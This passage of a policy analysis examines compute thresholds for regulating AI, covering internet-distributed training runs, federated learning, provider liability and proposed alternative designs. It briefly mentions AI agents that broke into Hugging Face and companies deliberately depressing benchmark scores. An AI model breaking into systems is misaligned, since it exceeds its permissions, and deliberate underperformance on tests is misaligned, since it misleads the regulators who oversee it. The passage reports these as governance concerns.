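Developers then compress what the sites share. For INTELLECT-1, they rounded each number from 32 bits to 8, and this and the rarer exchanges together cut traffic 400-fold. Covenant-72B was trained with SparseLoCo, a successor to DiLoCo that divides most of the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest differences in each. Each difference takes 2 bits, plus 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times fewer. Each site keeps what it didn't send and adds most of it to its next update.

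Because strangers could join, Covenant AI also needed protection against useless or harmful updates. A program called a validator tests a sample of the updates to see whether they reduce the model's errors. It gives a participant a negative score if their update helps more on random text than on the text they were assigned, which suggests copying. The run used at most 20 updates per round.

### What the distance costs

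Chips spend some of their time waiting for sites to exchange updates. INTELLECT-1's chips spent 95.7 per cent of their time training when all the sites were in the United States, but only 83 per cent when the sites spanned three continents. Lidin and colleagues report 94.5 per cent for Covenant-72B, which alternated 20 minutes of training with 70 seconds of communication. Seventy seconds seems too short for the connection speeds they give. A compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 20 of them at 500 megabits a second takes over ten minutes. Perhaps the participants had faster connections.

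Training across many sites also achieves less per operation, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight hurts performance as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued to 10,000 sites, a run would need about six times as many operations as a centralised one to perform as well. Nobody has tested this at close to that scale. If it does hold, an operation count overstates what a spread-out run can do, which is less dangerous for a threshold than understating it.

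The scores in the table come from Lidin and colleagues, and the operation counts are calculated with the parameter formula. MMLU consists of exam questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Model | Where it trained | Operations | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 |
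| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| K2 (LLM360) | One cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as two centrally trained models of similar size, K2 and Llama 2. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the models were trained on different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B scored well below K2 on a set of hard reasoning tasks (55.0 against 69.8). Consilience, a model from another group, did no better on MMLU than guessing among four answers.

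### How far this can grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. The compute used in these internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier compute had grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade.

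The twentyfold rate looks optimistic in light of Covenant-72B, which took eight times as many operations to train as INTELLECT-1, a model Prime Intellect had finished some 15 months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier, though two runs are weak evidence of a trend. MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026) relays a rival claim to the record, a company's statement that it trained a 107-billion-weight model in July 2025, but nobody can work out the number of operations without a token count.

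Training runs conducted over the internet are much closer to the fixed thresholds than to the frontier. Covenant-72B's training compute would have to grow 21-fold to reach the European threshold and 210-fold to reach the American one. If the compute used in internet runs grew fivefold a year, they would cross the European threshold in just under two years and the American one in a little over three. At twentyfold a year, they would cross the European threshold in about one year and the American one in just under two.

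Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to prevent this. It estimates that stronger compression would allow 64 times INTELLECT-1's compute, and that communicating while the chips keep training would multiply that by four. Together they would allow 1.5 × 10^25 operations, although no one has tried all these techniques at once. Covenant's design has its own bandwidth problem, because every participant downloads every accepted update. Bittensor, the cryptocurrency network that hosted the run, allows up to 192 participants per project, according to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*. With that many, each would download about 380 gigabytes per round.

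Finding the chips is the harder part. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak, enough for about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The computers behind Bitcoin are worth about 30 billion dollars, and Epoch AI estimates that the same sum would buy enough AI hardware for a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. From these two cases, it concludes that internet training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. I am wary of the comparison because neither project required participants to exchange gigabytes of data every 20 minutes.

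The starting point may also be lower than it seems. Epoch AI puts the throughput of Covenant's network at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, but the batch sizes and round times in the technical report imply about 7 × 10^16. The network would need about four months to reach 10^25 operations at the higher rate, but it would need nearly five years at the lower rate.

### How federated learning differs

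Federated learning uses almost the same steps, but its purpose is to train a model on people's data without collecting that data. A company sends a model to many phones, each phone trains it on its own user's data, and the company averages the changes that come back. Google has used this to improve the word suggestions on phone keyboards. The changes can still reveal something about the data, so companies often add further protection such as encryption.

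For INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the organisers chose public text and sent it to whoever had chips, and protecting privacy wasn't the aim. Participants contributed computing power, whereas phone users contribute mainly data.

Federated learning is also unlikely to reach a threshold soon. Suppose 10 million phones each train a 3-billion-weight model on 100,000 tokens, a large amount for one person to type. The total is 1.8 × 10^22 operations, less than a five-hundredth of the European threshold. These operations all count together because the phones improve one shared model, unlike copies that learn separately. Responsibility is also clear, because a single company designs the model, runs the averaging and ships the result. But a regulator couldn't check the token count against the text, which never leaves the phones.

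### Adding up the operations

The parameter formula gives one compute total for a model, whoever owns the chips. An organiser can forecast that total without knowing who will take part. For example, when fewer participants than expected joined Covenant-72B, Covenant AI lengthened the schedule and kept its token target.

The total may leave out rejected updates. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the run used updates from 16.9 of them. If the 1.1 trillion tokens cover only the accepted updates, counting the rest would raise the total by 44 per cent, to 6.9 × 10^23. The European Commission counts compute used to generate discarded synthetic samples but not compute used in failed experiments, and a rejected update resembles both.

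To use the hardware method, a regulator would need records from every participant, including when each machine was connected. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 chips at once. If all of them had run for the full 42 days at 36 per cent utilisation, training would have taken 1.4 × 10^23 operations, more than twice the figure from the parameter formula. The estimates differ largely because the run started with only four machines and others joined and left.

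Cloud companies can supply only part of this. Ansari notes that each provider's billing records cover only its own service, so they miss machines that people own and aren't combined across companies. If 1,000 participants shared a run of 10^25 operations equally, each would perform 10^22, at a cost of roughly 7,000 to 15,000 dollars at the prices used earlier. No single bill would stand out, which could also help someone conceal a run.

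A public ledger can supply some of the missing records. INTELLECT-2's ledger recorded each worker's contributions under a cryptographic address. The outside machines performed about 4.5 times as many operations as the central cluster, so a regulator with only the cluster's logs would have missed about four-fifths of the new compute. But an address doesn't identify the person who holds its key, and a ledger's operators have to record operations in a form a regulator can use.

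### Who answers for the model

Covenant-72B was trained with more compute than the European Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, so if it is on the EU market, someone should be meeting the basic duties for such models.

Covenant AI seems to fit the AI Act's definition of a provider, because it chose the training text, changed the learning rate during the run, fine-tuned the resulting model and published it under its own name. The participants supplied computing power under Covenant AI's rules, much as a cloud company does for a customer.

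Bittensor's role is less clear. The Opentensor Foundation controls its blockchain, according to CVJ.CH, and Bittensor's currency pays the participants. Running a payment system isn't the same as developing a model. But Covenant AI later left the network, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of having far more control than the project admits and using it to suspend payments to Covenant's projects. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* found no independent confirmation. If the accusation is true, someone outside Covenant AI could have deprived a training run of participants, though that still wouldn't make him the model's provider.

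Under California's SB 53, who counts as a frontier developer depends on who used the computing power, and an organiser can use other people's chips just as a company uses rented ones. On that reading, the organiser of a large enough run is a frontier developer, but a participant who did a thousandth of the work is not. The law's fuller duties apply only to developers with revenue above 500 million dollars a year, and a small organiser could direct a very large run without earning that much.

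Both definitions are harder to apply when training has no organiser. Suppose someone publishes training software anonymously, a program on a blockchain selects and pays for updates, and the participants vote on any changes. In Europe, there might be nobody who both developed the model and marketed it under their own name. In California, no participant would have used enough compute to meet the definition, unless a court treated the whole group as one person. Pluralis Research, another company in this field, already splits a model's weights between machines so that no participant needs to hold all of them. But each of the runs described here had a company that a regulator could write to.

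European rules require providers to protect models trained with more than 10^25 operations from theft, which even an identifiable provider would struggle to do. In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every site needs a complete copy of the weights to train. If training is open to everyone, any participant with suitable hardware can keep a copy, and the provider can't withhold the model if it later fails a safety test.

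## Proposals to index, lower, raise or replace the thresholds

Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the operations needed to cross the European threshold. Whether a regulator should want to know about such a model depends on the threshold's purpose. Lawmakers have to lower the threshold as training methods improve if they want to cover every model above some level of ability, but they have to raise it as the largest training runs grow if they want to examine only the most advanced models.

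The two aims diverge quickly. The EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Suppose that 10^25 operations was the right number then. By December 2026:

- a threshold that follows a fixed capability falls to 3.7 × 10^23, if methods improve threefold a year
- a threshold that keeps up with the largest runs rises to between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27, if they grow four- to fivefold a year

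The lower threshold, which covers Covenant-72B, and the higher one, which leaves out Grok 4, are at least 1,700 times apart. No threshold between them would do both.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says the threshold should reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but not whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while better hardware is a reason to raise it because more developers can pass a fixed number. Erben and colleagues, who want the European threshold at 10^26, add that society may adapt, since a once-dangerous model matters less when other models help defend against it. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other legal tools, mainly designation in the EU, for capabilities that have spread to models trained with less compute.

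Lowering the threshold also brings in many models that nobody worries about. The database behind Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* had 4 models above 10^25 at the end of 2023, but 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Falcon 180B, one of the older models, used ten times as much compute as the lowered threshold in the example, but did worse than Llama 3 8B, which took much less compute to train. Erben and colleagues mention applying a lower threshold only to models developed after a certain date, but think this would complicate the rules considerably.

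### Counting in effective compute

As methods improve, a threshold set in effective compute automatically falls when converted to ordinary operations. AI companies were the first to adopt the idea, using it to schedule safety tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of the same year used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 aimed for sixfold. Under Anthropic's rule, doubling both the number of operations and the efficiency of the methods was enough to require new tests.

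This works best inside one company, which knows its own methods and can compare each model with the previous one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning, which makes sense given how little compute R1's reinforcement learning took.

Comparing models from different companies is harder for a regulator because the efficiency factor depends on the baseline model. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B, so its effective compute is about 3.8 × 10^25 in Llama's terms. It beat Qwen2.5 72B on most tests, so its effective compute relative to that model is only somewhat above 7.8 × 10^24. The first figure is far above the European threshold, while the second may be below it.

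A law could avoid such comparisons by applying one average rate to everybody, but the choice of rate would then determine whether V3 is covered. If the threshold fell threefold a year from 10^25 operations in December 2023, it would be 3.33 × 10^24 when V3 came out a year later, just above V3's count of 3.29 × 10^24. If it fell sixfold a year, V3 would be well over it. By early 2026 the sixfold rate would also cover Covenant-72B, which performs about as well as Llama 2 70B from 2023. Llama 2 70B took less than 10^24 operations, so Covenant-72B would be covered only because the law applies the average rate of progress to every developer.

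Reinforcement learning makes the factor even harder to estimate. DeepSeek would have had to test R1 to know how much effective compute it gained, and a rule for deciding when to test is of little use once the testing is done. OpenAI's 2026 training precautions already depend on capability rather than compute.

The company triggers were also voluntary. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, says that all three top companies have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within two years. A statute would make the triggers binding, but it would not solve the problem of choosing a baseline.

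### A line tied to the largest run

The simplest design for regulators who want to cover only the most advanced models sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's forecast is the best argument for it. They expect 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 (90 per cent interval 103 to 306), but only 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with no upward trend.

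The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 165 is a running total and 14 to 16 is a yearly number. Subtracting the median for 2027 from the one for 2028 gives about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, which is still about three times the 15 near the largest run. The number of new models above the fixed threshold also keeps growing each year.

Kumar and Manning first project the total compute that developers will spend on training, then divide it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 per cent of the total, and each tenfold step down in size took about a tenth as much. On these assumptions, the expected number of models near the top is roughly:

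models within a factor of ten ≈ 2.3 / largest run's share of the year's training compute

The forecast stays flat because total compute cancels out. A share of 16 per cent, in the middle of the range used in the forecast, gives 14 or 15 models. But the share has varied a lot. GPT-3 took 46 per cent of the compute in the forecast's data for 2020, which would give only 5 models, while a share of 5 per cent would give 46. So the regulator's workload is stable only if the leading companies stay about as close together in compute as they have been. The proportions also date from before reasoning models.

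Erben and colleagues suggest such a moving threshold as one option, but list several problems with it. Developers can't plan around a number that depends on their competitors, and a company might time its announcements to move the threshold. The design also doesn't account for efficiency. To partly address these problems, they propose following the trend in large runs instead of the single largest run, and publishing projected ranges in advance, since training takes two to six months. A threshold reviewed every six months would have to allow for a doubling between reviews.

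The size of the largest run may also be secret. Public information suggests that GPT-6 Astra's total training compute could be from about 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of that could be from about 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission could use providers' confidential reports, but publishing the threshold would then reveal roughly how large the largest run was.

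A more basic difficulty is that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute, though meant to identify the leading models, might have missed GPT-5, the leading model when it came out in August 2025. The largest published estimate at the time was Grok 4's, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5 was above that.

### Low caps and limits on research

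MIRI's researchers want a much lower threshold, and they also want to slow the progress that would require lowering it further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, to prevent the creation of AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to build it safely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an earlier draft of a moratorium with a similar aim.

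Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could train another model like it, though people could keep using existing models. They chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training a dangerous capability takes, and they consider a cap that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

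Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring chips. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. An owner who obeyed the chip limit could therefore train a model without the required approval, but could hardly reach the banned range.

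Better algorithms would undo this. If the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold a year, a job that takes 16 chips today would take fewer than two after two years and less than one after three, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. At the rate MIRI itself later estimated for how fast followers catch up, 16- to 60-fold a year, the job would need one chip or less after a single year. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. An approach outside deep learning might also need far less compute from the start, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AI.

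The treaty would therefore restrict research towards more capable general models and research that makes the limits harder to verify. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would make sure that approved training runs used only permitted methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

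This proposal is the only one that tries to stop the drift instead of adjusting to it. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the limits might remain effective for longer than a threefold rate of efficiency gains implies, because the largest known gains appeared mainly at large scale, and people limited to 16 chips would miss much of them.

But a ban is a severe consequence to base on a crude measure. Heim and Koessler's case for compute as a first filter depends on duties that are light and easy to reverse, and stopping a field of research for what could be decades is neither. Scher and colleagues accept this burden because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or that a shorter pause with better testing would reduce it as much, has little reason to accept the treaty.

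Scher and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. Governments don't currently want such an agreement, and the caps cover only training, so they wouldn't stop someone from running an existing model with enough compute to make it dangerous. They say that controlling inference would take more intrusive measures, which is one reason they argue for acting early.

### Rules for companies instead of models

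Each of these designs needs an operation count for a particular model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A law can identify these developers by what they earn or what they spend on AI.

Any plausible threshold based on company spending would have covered OpenAI in 2025, whether or not GPT-5 was its largest training run. Rules for the company would also have covered its experiments and unreleased models, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Under such rules, regulators don't have to determine when a continuously trained model crosses a threshold, or which model each user's copy counts as.

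A spending test can miss capable models from companies that spend little. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training cost $5.3 million at $2 a chip-hour. DeepSeek also spent money on research and failed runs, but a regulator would need the company's accounts to know how much. A revenue test, like the one California uses for its fuller duties, is easier to check because companies already report revenue. However, it can miss a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sells almost nothing. A spending test would find that start-up, but it needs rules about salaries, rented chips and work done by partners.

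A spending threshold would also cover companies that build no frontier models, such as a carmaker developing self-driving software. Lawmakers can exclude them by requiring the company to have trained a large general-purpose model as well, but they then need a compute threshold to define "large", as in California. The US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare, and its rules would bind all frontier AI developers, so that term would still need a definition.

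*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how many people use a model, because harms such as bias grow with use. The measure suits such harms, but it would miss a little-used model that helps one person build a weapon.

### Testing for capability directly

If lawmakers care about capability, they could make capability the trigger. The Joint Research Centre published six outside studies on such questions in October 2025, including the one by Erben and colleagues. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, describe how a test could work:

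1. The regulator runs a wide range of models on several benchmarks.
2. It puts the results on a common scale, by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its spread.
3. It calculates the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
4. It picks a reference model, whose result becomes the threshold.

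A trial with 33 models and four benchmarks gave this formula, with each benchmark score written as a number between 0 and 1:

score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPQA-diamond is a set of very hard science questions, and MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a mathematics test. The formula captured 69 per cent of the variation between models, and leaving out any one benchmark barely changed the models' ranking. The researchers used GPT-4o as an example reference model.

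| Model | Training operations | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 3.8 × 10^25 (outside estimate) | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.4 × 10^24 | −2.66 |

The first four rows show almost the reverse of the pattern the compute threshold relies on. V3 and Qwen are above the capability line with training compute below 10^25, while Llama is below the line with almost four times 10^25.

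The last row is wrong because R1 kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. As a result, one of the best reasoning models of the time scored worse than Llama 2 7B. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and call the trial a proof of concept. But they also propose running the more expensive tests only on models that score at least 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro. R1 scored 49.9, so under that rule the regulator would not have tested it further.

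A company could produce such a result on purpose. To prevent this, Hobbhahn and colleagues rely partly on reputation, since customers avoid a model that scores badly, and partly on precise instructions for each test. If the regulator gets a much better result with the company's stated method, the regulator's result counts. This rule deters cheating better on question-and-answer tests than on tests of agents, where the surrounding software gives a company more ways to limit a model's performance.

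Capability tests don't resolve the conflict between lowering and raising thresholds either. Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the benchmarks and the reference model every six months, and by July 2025 they already thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 was a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. An early version of o1 scored 2.79 in their trial. If that score were the threshold, V3 would no longer be covered, though its capabilities would be unchanged. A regulator worried about a particular skill would have to keep the old reference and accept that the number of covered models would keep growing.

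### Testing a model that doesn't exist yet

The tests also come late, because they can't be run until there is a model to test. By then, a developer may have spent months training the model without the security that the tests show it needs. A model can also do harm before release, as OpenAI's incidents show.

As a partial remedy, Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer could run early tests to predict how the finished model will perform, and a regulator could add requirements if the predictions are concerning. Testing saved versions during training would also help. Neither works well for a gain like R1's, which came after pre-training and was much larger than one would expect from the added compute. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) addresses models that somebody modifies later. When training changes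 a model a great deal with few operations, behavioural change is a better basis than the European one-third rule for judging whether the modified model is new.

The regulator must also decide how much of the software around a model to include in the test, which can determine the result for an agent with a memory. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) says it is important to consider this software because it affects how well the model performs, but leaves open how much of it to include.

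### Five cases under five designs

The table applies one version of each design to cases from earlier sections. The indexed threshold is 10^25 operations in December 2023 and falls by a factor of three each year. The company rule uses an invented threshold of $1 billion a year in AI development spending, and the capability test uses GPT-4o's score. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's retrained coding model. The agent with memory is IBM's and is built on DeepSeek-V3.2.

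| Case | Indexed threshold | Tenth of the largest run | MIRI's caps | Company spending | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Borderline | Missed | Banned | Depends on DeepSeek's accounts | Caught |
| GPT-5 | Almost certainly caught | Unknown | Almost certainly banned | Caught | Caught |
| Composer 2.5 | Caught | Missed | Banned | Probably caught, through Cursor's new owner | Probably caught |
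| Agent with memory | Base model caught, memory ignored | Missed | Allowed if the base model already exists | Depends on who builds it | Base model probably caught, memory only if tested |
| Covenant-72B | Missed | Missed | Needs approval | Probably missed | Missed |
| Earliest decision | Before training | Before training, unless the line moves | Before training | Before any model exists | After training, or partly during it |
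| What the regulator must know | Operations and the rate of efficiency gains | Operations and the size of everyone else's runs | Operations, where the chips are and what researchers work on | Accounts and ownership | Scores under agreed conditions |

A threshold tied to the largest training run would not definitely cover any of the models discussed here. V3 fell just short of the threshold based on Google's Gemini Ultra, which used 5 × 10^25 operations and was the largest run in Kumar and Manning's data when V3 came out. Composer 2.5 was further below, with an estimated total of 1.4 to 3.8 × 10^25 operations against a threshold of 5 × 10^25 if Grok 4 was still the largest known run. This kind of threshold is acceptable if the regulator wants a short list of the largest projects, but not if it wants to know about strong models trained with relatively little compute.

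Failing to cover Covenant-72B matters little at present, because models of similar ability have been public since 2023. MIRI's proposed treaty would cover it, through both the organiser and the participants. Each participant was expected to contribute at least eight B200 chips. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each participant's machines would exceed the treaty's limit of 16 H100s and would have to move to a monitored site. This is an advantage over rules that can be enforced only by contacting an organiser, though it requires finding the chips.

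None of the designs suits the agent with memory well. Building the memory took no training, so every method based on operations gives the same result with or without it. The four benchmarks in Hobbhahn and colleagues' trial would probably not detect the gain either, because they consist of separate questions and short programs, while the memory helps with long tasks in software the agent has used before. A company rule could require the builder to test the whole agent, but only if the builder is large enough to be covered.
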